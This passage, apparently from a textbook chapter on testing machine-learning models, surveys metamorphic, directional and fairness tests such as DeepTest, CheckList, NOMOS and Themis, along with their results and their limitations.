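The column for simple changes covers everything except fog and rain. The last column comes from a search for combinations of these changes that activated parts of the network that earlier images had left inactive.

With λ = 5 the total is 6,339 violations. One network in fog accounts for 4,112 of them, so the total gives little evidence about the other two networks or other kinds of change. Fog is also the only single type of change that still produced thousands of violations with the loosest tolerance, so at least one of these networks steered badly in artificial fog regardless of the choice of λ.

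DeepTest's developers checked the violations by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms, which is 2% overall but 8% for the simple changes. They had already tried to remove changes that went too far, such as a 30° rotation, after which nobody can say what the steering angle should be without looking at the picture. Their filter dropped any simple change that raised the network's average error by more than a small amount. But a network's error also rises when the change is valid and the network handles it badly. If a network had steered badly on nearly every slightly brightened image, the filter would have discarded the brightness test and hidden the fault. A limit that people set by looking at the altered images would not have this problem.

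DeepTest made its fog and rain with image-editing filters, and acknowledges that real weather may look different. *DeepRoad* (2018) tried to make the weather more realistic. Like DeepTest, it tests networks that turn images into steering angles, but it compares a network's output for the altered image with its output for the original, so it needs no human steering angle. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), DeepRoad produces its weather scenes with a model that combines two kinds of image-generating network. The review rates the images as better than DeepTest's, but notes that the tester has to train the generator first. A generator can also cause new false alarms. If it moves a lane marking while adding the weather, the test may flag a network that is right to steer differently.

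Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, tested an obstacle detector that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. They added points outside the area where the car drives and checked the detector's output for the area inside. A few stray points outside that area must not make an obstacle inside it disappear. This relation avoids some of the difficulties with steering angles, because the tester doesn't have to decide how many degrees of difference are acceptable, and a missing obstacle is more serious than a slightly different angle.

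These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about driving. The networks that DeepTest examined control only steering, not braking or acceleration, so we can't use the counts to estimate how often a complete driving system would fail in fog. The relations used in the experiments are still useful as patterns for new tests if the tester works out the range and tolerance again.

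### What a single score hides

A test over a range produces a result for every image at every step. A common single-number summary is robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly in every version. If robust accuracy is 66% over 31 rotations, the model misclassified 34% of the images at least once. The score would be the same whether those mistakes came at 2° or only at 15°.

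Liao argues that this is not enough to judge a model by. A model that works well up to 10° but fails badly beyond that gets a poor score, even though it might suit a camera that never tilts that far. An ordinary average has the same weakness. Suppose one model classifies 95% of images correctly at every whole degree from −10° to 10°, and 45% at the ten steps outside that range. Its average over the 31 steps is about 79%. A model that scores 79% at every step has about the same average but would be a much worse choice for a camera that tilts by at most 5°.

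Liao proposes replacing the single score with a grid called a variance matrix. With 31 rotations, the grid has 31 rows and 31 columns, and each cell shows how much the model's output typically differs between two of the rotations. The diagonal is zero because it compares each rotation with itself. Ideally, the differences grow smoothly towards the corners that compare −15° with 15°. A sudden jump may mean that the model can't handle one particular rotation, and a lopsided pattern may mean that it handles left and right rotations differently.

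Liao shows twelve image classifiers whose robust accuracy over this range lies between 64.3% and 68.0%, but whose matrices look quite different. One matrix is jagged because a few images produced extreme values inside the network. The network had classified all of these images correctly, though with low confidence, so accuracy scores would not have revealed them. Three specialists examined the matrices and training records of all twelve classifiers and, by majority vote, accepted five as invariant and rejected seven.

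Because inspecting matrices by hand is slow, Liao also trained small models to predict the specialists' verdicts from the matrices. For rotation, the best model matched the specialists' verdicts on 91% of a set of photograph classifiers, compared with 77% for a simple cut-off on robust accuracy. For a set of digit classifiers, the figures were 88% and 83%.

These percentages probably make the matrices look better than they are. The guidelines required the specialists to accept a network only if its training had included enough rotated images, and to reject one that had learned from corrupted labels. The verdicts therefore depend partly on how a network was trained, so a method can match them without being better at predicting how the network will behave.

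The matrices that Liao computes from a network's final output can also miss a change in the predicted class, because they compare the network's highest confidence at two rotations, whichever class it belongs to. A network that is 90% sure of "cat" at 0° and 90% sure of "dog" at 10° would show no difference. A plain chart of the violation rate at each angle would catch this. It would also show how far the camera can tilt before the model starts to fail, which is what most developers want to know.

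Such a chart needs changes that have a natural order, such as changes in angle. Backgrounds have no such order, and Liao covers them in a later chapter, whose main results appeared at a 2025 computer-vision conference. His method cuts out the main object, places it in front of other scenes, and ranks the scenes using data on which things tend to appear together in photographs. The tester can then see whether a model fails as soon as the surroundings become slightly unusual or only when they make no sense.

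## Directional expectation tests

In an invariance test, the tester only has to decide how much difference between two outputs to ignore. In a directional expectation test, the tester must also decide which way the output should move and whether it has to move at all. These choices determine how many wrong behaviours the test can catch.

### Forms of expectation

Let x be the source input, x′ the follow-up input and M(x) the model's output for x. The most cautious form is weak monotonicity, which only forbids a move in the wrong direction that exceeds a tolerance t:

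M(x′) ≥ M(x) − t.

Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, add a compliment such as "You are extraordinary." to a tweet and report a violation if the sentiment score falls by more than 0.1. If the change should lower the score, the tester checks for a rise instead.

A stricter form requires the score to rise, M(x′) > M(x). Unlike weak monotonicity, this catches a model that ignores the change.

When the model outputs a label, the tester can require any different label, M(x′) ≠ M(x), or specify the correct one, M(x′) = b. Ribeiro and colleagues specify the label when they test models that judge whether two questions are duplicates. If one question asks for the population of England and the tester changes the other to ask about Turkey, the model must predict "not duplicates".

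The expected effect of negation is harder to specify. Adding "not" to "The food is good" should change the label from positive to negative. But Ribeiro and colleagues accept either positive or neutral for "The food is not poor", and they expect "This aircraft is not private" to be neutral, as it would be without the "not". A test that negates every sentence and requires the label to change would wrongly fail a model that labels both aircraft sentences neutral. The test needs to be limited to sentences that express an opinion.

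If the output is a set, the tester can use an inclusion relation, M(x′) ⊆ M(x). In *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, Segura, Parejo and colleagues give the example of a YouTube search for videos about marathons made within 50 km of New York. Narrowing the search to 20 km should return a subset of those videos. This assumes that the program returns every match. If it returned only the ten best, the narrower search could correctly include a video that ranked eleventh in the wider one.

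To compare the forms, suppose a model puts each input into one of five ordered grades. Two runs can then produce 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of outputs, and each form rules out some of them:

| Requirement | Formula | Combinations ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| A named grade | M(x′) = b | 20 |
| Strict increase | M(x′) > M(x) | 15 |
| Weak monotonicity, no tolerance | M(x′) ≥ M(x) | 10 |
| Weak monotonicity, tolerance of one grade | M(x′) ≥ M(x) − 1 | 6 |
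| Some other grade | M(x′) ≠ M(x) | 5 |

"Some other label" is the weakest expectation, and it gets weaker as the number of labels grows. With k labels, it rules out only one in k combinations of original and new labels, which is half of them with two labels and a tenth with ten. In a three-label sentiment test, a model could pass by labeling "The food is not good" neutral instead of negative.

Inclusion needs a separate calculation because its outputs are sets. Five videos can form 32 possible sets, so two searches can produce 1,024 combinations. Inclusion rules out 781 of them (76%). Requiring only that the narrower search return no more videos than the wider one rules out 386 (38%), so it is worth comparing the videos themselves and not just their number. A program that returns nothing for the narrower search always passes, even under inclusion.

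These counts treat all combinations as equally likely, which they won't be for a real model. And a form that rules out more is better only if the correct outputs satisfy it.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to repay, and the lender grants loans to applicants who score 0.60 or above. A tester raises each applicant's income by $10,000 and changes nothing else. The software reports scores to two decimal places, and the tolerance for weak monotonicity is 0.02.

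| Applicant | Score before | Score after | Weak monotonicity | Strict increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.62 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 0.71 | 0.70 | Pass | Violation |
| C | 0.64 | 0.55 | Violation | Violation |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pass | Violation |
| E | 0.40 | 0.40 | Pass | Violation |

Applicant C is the clearest failure, since a pay rise leads the lender to refuse the loan. If the expectation is right, the correct score rises or stays the same, so the errors in C's two scores must add up to at least 0.09, the size of the drop. At least one of the scores is therefore wrong by 0.045 or more. A test that compared only the lender's decisions would also catch C, but it would miss a drop from 0.95 to 0.65, because the lender would grant the loan both times.

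B's small drop may be noise, which is why the test has a tolerance. But if every extra $10,000 lowered the score by 0.015, each step would pass even though ten steps would lower it by 0.15. A tester can catch this by also comparing the first score with the last.

D and E look alike to both tests, although only E gives cause for concern. Many classifiers first calculate a number s that can take any value, then squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula

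score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose an extra $10,000 always adds 0.5 to s. A score of 0.50 then rises to 0.62 and a score of 0.90 to 0.94, but a score of 0.998 rises only to 0.9988. If D is the applicant at 0.998, the software rounds both of D's scores to 1.00, and this ceiling effect causes a false alarm in the strict test. Requiring a rise of at least 0.05 would cause another, because the applicant at 0.90 would also fail. E's score has plenty of room to rise, so the model may not be using E's income.

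If the tester can see s, comparing its values before and after the change avoids the problem. Otherwise, the tester might require a strict increase only when the first score is below 0.95, and weak monotonicity above that. But the rule would then depend on each model's scores, so two models would face different tests. *JevBench* (2026), a set of consistency tests for models that attach probabilities to their decisions, avoids this by letting a relation's conditions depend on the case but never on the model's output. For the loan test, this would mean choosing the applicants for the strict test from their records alone.

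### Searching for counterexamples

The loan test tries one pay rise per applicant and could easily miss the few combinations of features where the model fails. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, search for such combinations. They call a model weakly monotone in a feature if raising that feature while the others stay fixed never lowers the output. In a strongly monotone model, raising the feature never lowers the output, however the other features change.

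The strong version is far too demanding for loans. If two applicants have the same income, neither may get a lower output, because neither has less income than the other. Their outputs must therefore be equal, so a model that is strongly monotone in income must ignore everything except income.

A model can violate even weak monotonicity when its training data satisfy it. In Sharma and Wehrheim's example, the loans given to five past customers stayed the same or grew as income or contract length rose. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, can fit all five customers yet offer a "high" loan to someone with an income of $30,000 and a contract length of 9, and only a "medium" loan to someone with the same income and a contract length of 10.

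For a tree this small, a person could find the fault by reading it. Larger models are harder, so the search works on an imitation:

1. Collect the model's outputs for a sample of inputs, mostly random, and train a decision tree to reproduce them.
2. Translate the tree into logical formulas and add the condition that the feature goes up while the output goes down.
3. Give the formulas to Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or reports that none exist.
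4. Run the real model on any pair that Z3 finds. If the output falls there too, the pair is a genuine counterexample.
5. If it doesn't, add the real model's outputs to the tree's training data wherever the tree got them wrong, retrain the tree and search again.

Retraining is slow, so the method first gets several pairs from each tree. It can exclude the value just found, so that Z3 replaces a contract length of 9 with 8 and then 7. It can also reverse one of the tree's conditions to search a different branch. If Z3 finds nothing, the tree is monotone, but the model it approximates may not be.

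Sharma and Wehrheim trained 90 models by applying nine algorithms to ten data sets. Their search found counterexamples to monotonicity in 68 models, compared with 58 for a random method that spreads its test pairs widely and 42 for an ordinary random testing tool. The search also found counterexamples in two of the ten models trained with LightGBM, which they had set to produce monotone models. The random methods found none in those ten. However, they did find counterexamples in nine models that the search had missed, all trained on two data sets that the algorithms fitted poorly. At least 77 of the 90 models are therefore not monotone.

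The search stops at the first success, as an adversarial attack does, so these figures don't measure how many real applicants a model would treat wrongly. The tree was trained mostly on random inputs, and a counterexample may describe a person who is very unlikely to exist.

### Expectations over several runs

Monotonicity is one case of a broader class. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, use the term k-safety property for a requirement that takes k runs of a program to check. "Refuse anyone with no income" needs one run. "If the model refuses an applicant and the applicant's income falls, the refusal must stand" needs two:

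M(x) = refuse and income′ < income ⇒ M(x′) = refuse.

If 0 is a refusal and 1 is a loan, this means M(x′) ≤ M(x), which is weak monotonicity for a yes-or-no decision.

Christakis and colleagues designed a language called NOMOS for writing such properties. A specification has a precondition on the inputs, marked "requires", then ordinary Python code that runs the model, then a condition on the outputs, marked "ensures". One example uses COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. The specification takes an offender's record, adds between one and ten felonies, and requires the new total to be at most 20. The model rates both versions as low, medium or high risk, and the second rating must be no lower than the first. The software turns the specification into a test program five to six times as long and discards any pair of records that breaks the precondition.

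They wrote 32 properties for seven data sets and ran 5,000 tests per property, repeating everything with ten random seeds. The table gives the results for neural networks, with the average number of distinct violations:

| Data set | Task | Properties | Properties violated | Distinct violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Predict reoffending | 12 | 7 | 960 |
| GermanCredit | Judge credit risk | 10 | 6 | 295 |
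| MNIST | Read handwritten digits | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| SpeechCommand | Recognise spoken commands | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| HotelReview | Judge sentiment | 4 | 4 | 3,288 |
| LunarLander | Land a simulated spacecraft | 2 | 2 | 3,459 |
| BipedalWalker | Make a simulated robot walk | 2 | 2 | 444 |

Christakis and colleagues also tested decision trees on the first two data sets. Across both types of model, they found violations of 26 of the 32 properties. The lack of violations for the other six is weak evidence in the models' favor, because four of those properties concerned features that almost never affected the models' outputs.

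The hotel results are the most worrying of those for ordinary classifiers. Under one property, adding the complaints from one review to another must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Testing it found about 795 distinct violations in 5,000 tests, a rate of at least about 16%. The digit and speech properties require a model that classifies a blurred or noisy input correctly to also classify the clean version correctly. They are less convenient to use because the tester needs the correct label.

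On COMPAS, tests that added misdemeanours to a record found about 620 distinct violations in the neural network, but tests that removed them found only four. The two properties are equivalent over all possible records, because a pair that violates one also violates the other when the source and follow-up inputs are swapped, so the difference must come from which pairs the tests tried. Adding offences probably produced many records with more misdemeanours than was common in the training data, whereas a record with few misdemeanours leaves little to remove. It therefore makes sense to test in both directions.

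The test of the spacecraft property has the program play ten games from one starting position and ten from the same position with the ground lower, which gives the spacecraft more time to land. Each pair of games uses the same random seed, so bad luck can't make the easier game harder. The program must land successfully at least as often with the lower ground.

Christakis and colleagues then used violations from this game to train new controllers. Some training games began from positions that had caused violations, and the share of these games grew as training went on. They trained ten controllers this way and ten normally, saving versions during training. If we take the version with the fewest violations from each run, the new method had fewer violations in eight of the ten comparisons and tied in two, averaging 10.9 violations against 16.7 for normal training. If we take the version with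 the highest game score instead, the new method scored higher in nine comparisons. These results are encouraging, but they come from one simple game, and the method was not tried on the credit or crime models.

Tests with many runs are slow, and companies often charge for each use of a model. Some runs are unnecessary. For example, if the model grants the first loan, the rule about refusals can't fail, so the test doesn't need a second run. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) extends NOMOS with a tool that reorders the runs to skip the more expensive ones. With this tool, NOMOS found as many violations as before and was typically 33% faster.

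### When features move together

The loan example changed income and nothing else, but real features are correlated. A person who earns more probably has a different job, larger savings and a lower debt-to-income ratio. The follow-up input may therefore describe an applicant who couldn't exist, and a strange score for such an applicant may be harmless.

A change to one column can also alter the meaning of another. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), one column of the German credit data gives the loan instalments as a percentage of disposable income. If a tester doubles the amount borrowed but keeps the number of months and the percentage the same, the instalments roughly double, so the applicant's disposable income must have roughly doubled too. Christakis and colleagues expect that asking for more credit never improves an applicant's chances, and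 their decision tree broke this rule in about 122 distinct tests. If those tests changed only the amount, some of the violations may be defensible because the applicant's implied income also rose.

A tester can reduce the problem by restricting the cases the relation covers. The COMPAS test does this with its limit of 20 felonies, and *JevBench* includes such a condition in every relation's definition. For loans, the tester might allow only pay rises of up to 10%, or discard applicants who resemble nobody in the lender's records. The result then applies only to the remaining applicants.

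Connected features can also change together. If an applicant owes $15,000 and their income rises from $30,000 to $50,000, their debt ratio should fall from 50% to 30%. Both changes favour the applicant, so the score still shouldn't go down. Leaving the ratio at 50% would imply a debt of $25,000, an unintended increase of $10,000.

Sharma and Wehrheim define a version of monotonicity for groups of features that fits this case. A model that is weakly monotone in every feature of the group over all possible inputs must also pass when several features improve at once, because the tester could make the changes one at a time. A joint test doesn't need the intermediate inputs, some of which would describe inconsistent applicants. However, it can miss a wrong response to one feature if the response to another outweighs it. For example, the model passes if the higher income wrongly lowers the score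 by 0.05 and the lower debt ratio raises it by 0.12. The test also can't be used when the changes should move the score in opposite directions, as when an applicant earns more and asks for a larger loan.

Neither remedy helps if the expected direction is in doubt. For one data set, Sharma and Wehrheim expect the predicted chance of earning at least $50,000 to rise with age, working hours, capital gains and education. They chose such features partly based on their own assumptions, and age is questionable because earnings often fall late in life. A tester could limit the age test to people under 50, or report it separately from undisputed relations.

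A directional expectation test can give the wrong result if the data are mislabelled, even when the expected direction is sensible. Christakis and colleagues expect that a worse credit history will never help an applicant. In WU Vienna's copy of the original code list for the German credit data, the last of the five credit history categories combines a "critical account" with having credit at other banks, which needn't be a bad sign. The UCI Machine Learning Repository also warns of "severe errors in the coding information" for this widely used version. If a tester relied on codes in the wrong order, a model that had learned the true pattern would fail the test.

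Much disagreement about the expected direction comes from an unstated causal assumption. If two loan applicants have the same savings but one earns twice as much, the higher earner has saved a smaller share of their income and might be more careless with money, so an accurate model could reasonably give them a lower score. But giving an applicant a pay rise doesn't make them careless. The tester should say whether the test compares two different people or one person before and after a change, and which other features the change would affect.

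Christakis and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate model could violate one of their properties. In that case the correct function doesn't have the property either, so the violation is not evidence of a wrong prediction. A lender might still want a policy that nobody loses a loan because of a pay rise. Sharma and Wehrheim note that monotonicity makes decisions to accept or reject people easier to justify. A violation then shows that the model breaks the lender's policy, even if its risk estimate is right.

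## CheckList: both kinds of test applied to language classifiers

Sentences, unlike loan applications, have no fixed list of features that a tester can go through one at a time, so it is hard to know what to change or when to stop. Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList, a method and free software tool, to give testers of language models something similar to work through. Their paper on it won the award for best overall paper at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

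### The grid

CheckList arranges tests in a grid, with linguistic capabilities as rows and types of test as columns. Software engineers commonly test each component of a program separately, but developers seldom build a language model one component at a time, so it usually has no separate component for a capability such as negation. To test negation, the tester runs the whole model on sentences that contain it and checks the outputs.

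Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typing errors and irrelevant additions, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (who a word such as "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logical consistency.

Two of the columns are invariance tests and directional expectation tests. The third is the minimum functionality test, a set of simple examples with known labels that all target one behaviour. For example, a sentiment classifier must label "That cabin crew is extraordinary." as positive. The idea comes from unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A minimum functionality test is not metamorphic, because the tester compares each output with a label rather than with another output. It can therefore catch a classifier that labels everything positive, which would pass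 every invariance test.

Here is part of the grid for Google's sentiment service. Each entry is a violation rate, except for minimum functionality tests, where it is the share of wrong labels. A dash means the combination has no test.

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
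| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

The row for names shows why it helps to fill in more than one column. Google's service made no mistakes on the simple labelled examples, but changing a place name in a real tweet altered its output about a fifth of the time.

### From template to failure rate

The negation test starts from a template:

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

Suppose the tester lists two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"). The software combines them in every way to produce 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, such as "I can't say I like the flight." All 12 are negative, so the tester only has to label the template. With 20 entries in each list, one label would cover 8,000 sentences. This reduces the work of labeling, but only for sentences simple enough to come from a template.

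The tool uses RoBERTa, a language model that can predict missing words, to help fill the lists. For the gap in "I really ___ the flight", its predictions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts by sentiment. Google's service misclassified 76.4% of the negation examples.

CheckList runs the city test on unlabelled tweets to airlines. It records a violation only if the predicted label changes and the model's probability moves by more than 0.1, so a tweet that barely crosses the boundary between two labels doesn't count. Google's violation rate was 20.8%. If every change was valid and each tweet had one altered version, this implies an average error rate of at least 10.4%.

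In the directional expectation test that adds an insult such as "You are lame", Google's sentiment score rose by more than the 0.1 tolerance in 34.6% of cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on three commercial services and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that had learned sentiment from movie reviews. The research models had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on such reviews. The table gives failure rates in percent:

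| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a random link or user name | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Add an insult | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Add a compliment | Directional | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
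| "The company is Australian." | Minimum functionality | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

BERT probably detected the insults, because it also correctly labelled every simple sentence with a clearly positive or negative adjective. Its failure rate of 0.0 for insults is weak evidence by itself, since a model that ignored the added sentence would also pass.

The last row is unfair to the research models. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an output as neutral if the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds. The research models were trained only on positive and negative examples, so little in their training would lead them to produce such a probability.

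Ribeiro and colleagues report that the research models did better than all the commercial services on almost every test, excluding those that depend on "neutral". This is true of most of the labelled tests they published, but not of the invariance tests, where Microsoft's service had a lower violation rate than BERT on four of the five.

An ordinary benchmark can miss a model's failures on negation. About 18% of the movie reviews set aside for evaluation contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly. But it misclassified 84.8% of template sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A real review that contains "not" probably has other words that give away its sentiment, which the template sentences leave out.

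### Duplicate questions and reading comprehension

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Both were about 91% accurate, which is higher than human accuracy on this benchmark.

One directional expectation test changes a name in only one of two duplicate questions, for example from Donald Trump to John Green, so the questions should no longer be duplicates. BERT still called them duplicates in 35.1% of these tests and RoBERTa in 30.1%. Another test keeps a question's first word and names and uses a language model to rewrite the rest, so the new question should no longer be a duplicate. BERT failed 30.0% of these tests and RoBERTa 32.8%.

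Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on names. This fits the rewriting test, where the names stayed the same and the models failed to detect the new meaning, but not the John Green test, where a model that relied heavily on names would have detected the difference. The models seem to have given names too much weight in some questions and too little in others.

An invariance test that swaps the order of the two questions changed BERT's answer in 4.4% of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2%. These rates are low, but the violations are unlikely to be false alarms, because if one question duplicates another, the second must also duplicate the first.

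Minimum functionality tests can also be misleading when every example has the same label. RoBERTa made no mistakes on pairs such as "How can I become a person who is not biased?" and "How can I become a biased person?", which are not duplicates. But it got 88.6% wrong when the pairs were duplicates, as with becoming "a positive person" and becoming "a person who is not negative". A model that answered "not duplicates" whenever only one question contained "not" would produce much the same results. The tester needs both sets to see this pattern, because the first set alone would suggest that RoBERTa understood negation.

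For reading comprehension, Ribeiro and colleagues tested a larger version of BERT that scored 93.2 out of 100 on a standard benchmark. Swapping two neighbouring letters in the question changed the model's answer in 11.6% of the tests. In one test, "duty" became "udty" and the answer changed from 7 million to 5 million. The model also failed every example of one simple negation test. For instance, given that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, it answered "Mark" to the question of who is not an actor.

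The model also made errors on sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is." When asked who the doctor was, it wrongly picked the man in 89.1% of these examples. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it was wrong in only 3.2%. The bias was reversed for secretaries. The model wrongly picked the woman in 60.5% of examples where the man was the secretary, and wrongly picked the man in 4.0% of examples where the woman was.

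### What the user studies measured

To see whether CheckList helps people who already test their models carefully, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already used public benchmarks and its own test sets, including one for negation, and added new examples whenever customers reported a bug. With CheckList, the team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. Half of the 30 were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split between invariance and directional expectation tests. Some tests covered things the researchers hadn't considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied complaints like "I wish it was good".

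The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them in the next version. This is good evidence that existing test sets had left gaps. But without a comparison group, we can't tell whether five hours of careful thought without CheckList would also have turned up new bugs. The researchers also helped write the code.

The other study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, each spent two hours testing the BERT model for duplicate questions. Six had no guidance, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template tools. The table shows the average per person:

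| | No guidance | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of tools wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new rater reached nearly the same totals.

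The list of capabilities accounted for most of the gain, raising the number of bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. The templates added only 0.7, which could easily be chance with six people per group. All 18 testers wrote only minimum functionality tests because time was short, so the study supports giving testers a list of capabilities but provides no evidence about invariance or directional expectation tests. Neither study tracked the bugs after they were found, so we don't know whether fixing them spared users any harm.

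### How much depends on the templates

Ribeiro and colleagues ran many tests on sentiment and published a selection with high failure rates, so the rates in the tables are not typical of the models' performance. The models are also long out of date.

A more lasting problem is that the failure rates depend on who writes the templates. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021), five people at Microsoft wrote templates for the same detector of offensive content. They followed the same guidelines but worked independently, and each wrote 18 to 25 templates. The detector's overall failure rate was 20% with one person's templates and 38% with another's.

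Some of this gap could arise because some people wrote more examples for the harder capabilities, but the results also differed within a single capability. For violent content, the failure rate was 0.2% with one set and 21% with another. A developer who had only the first set would have thought the problem was solved. Each set took between half a day and two days to write. Bhatt and colleagues also note that people can keep writing templates indefinitely, and that it is unclear how many rounds without a new bug would justify stopping.

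They asked for offensive examples only, since the detector was mainly meant to avoid missing any, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have passed every labelled test. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem. Its tests cover 29 behaviours of hate speech detectors and include harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as replies that quote an attack in order to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues chose the behaviours from earlier research and interviews with civil society groups, and had people check the examples.

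Templates can also miss failures on sentences close to the ones they generate. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022), Ribeiro and Lundberg present AdaTest, in which GPT-3 generates new tests similar to those that came closest to failing, and a person keeps the valid ones. Ten experts used AdaTest and CheckList for eight minutes per task, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, even on topics where the same Microsoft service had failed 0% and 4% of the CheckList tests. For example, the service labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral.

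The fairness tests had a similar gap. In 2020 the commercial services correctly labelled all sentences like "I am a black woman." neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this didn't prove the services were fair. AdaTest soon found that Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" negative. However, AdaTest searches for failures much as an attacker would, so its results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter those failures.

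### Later uses and the state of the tool

Other researchers have adapted CheckList to many tasks. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists versions for machine translation, clinical text and twelve varied languages, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the hate speech tests to ten languages. *Beyond Value* (2022) applies the approach outside language, to agents that plan their actions. Some recent papers use "checklist" for something else. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), it means a list of criteria a language model uses to grade a text.

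The software has changed little in recent years. Its latest release was in May 2021, according to the package index piwheels, and its code last changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms's *marcotcr/checklist*. The software is still available, and its documentation, *CheckList* (2020), explains how to run the original tests on a new model. The download includes the outputs of all five sentiment models, so anyone can recompute the published failure rates even though the commercial services have since changed.

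## Tests that change a person's protected attributes

Fairness is one of the ten capabilities CheckList covers, and an ordinary invariance test can check part of it. The tester changes a person's name, pronoun, age or stated group, leaves the rest of the input alone, and checks that the model's decision stays the same. The attribute being tested is usually protected, such as race or sex, which means that law or policy forbids basing certain decisions on it.

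### Changing one column of a table

If the input is a row in a table, the tester can change a single column. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, automated this with a tool called Themis, which works as follows:

1. Invent a person by picking a random permitted value for every column.
2. Run the model on that person.
3. Change the protected attribute to each of its other values, keep the other columns fixed and run the model again.
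4. Count the person if any of these changes alters the decision.
5. Repeat with new people until the estimate is precise enough.

The result is the share of people whose decision changes. If the true share is 11%, a random sample of about 260 people is enough to estimate it to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. Galhotra and colleagues call this measure the causal discrimination score, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a similar "Unfairness Score".

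A more familiar measure, which compares average outcomes between groups, can miss discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 30% of green applicants and 30% of purple applicants, but chooses the green ones based on their savings and the purple ones at random. The approval rates are equal, yet many applicants would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group.

Galhotra and colleagues found a similar case among 20 classifiers trained on census or credit data. A decision tree built with a method meant to prevent gender discrimination predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing the gender column altered the prediction for 11.27% of people, and changing race altered it for 38.40%.

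These people were random combinations of column values, so the percentages don't describe a real population. Themis can also run on a sample of real records, which would suit a lender better. In the credit data, the test changed marital status along with gender because one column combined them.

Random sampling finds few examples when a model rarely discriminates. A later tool, Aequitas, therefore starts with random sampling, then makes small changes to the unprotected columns of each person whose decision changed when the protected attribute did, according to a survey also called *Fairness Testing* (2022). It assumes that similar people will reveal the same fault. Aequitas also retrains the model to reduce the discrimination it found, according to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019). As with other searches for failures, the number of examples it finds doesn't measure how common they are.

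### Names on job applications

For text, testers often change only the name. Before language models existed, economists sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model was asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview and answered "yes" or "no".

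Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a "yes", c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and N the number of pairs. Then

callback gap = (b − c) / N,

share of changed decisions = (b + c) / N.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but add up in the share. The table gives both for five of the models, with a positive gap favouring White names:

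| Model | Released | b | c | Callback gap (points) | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
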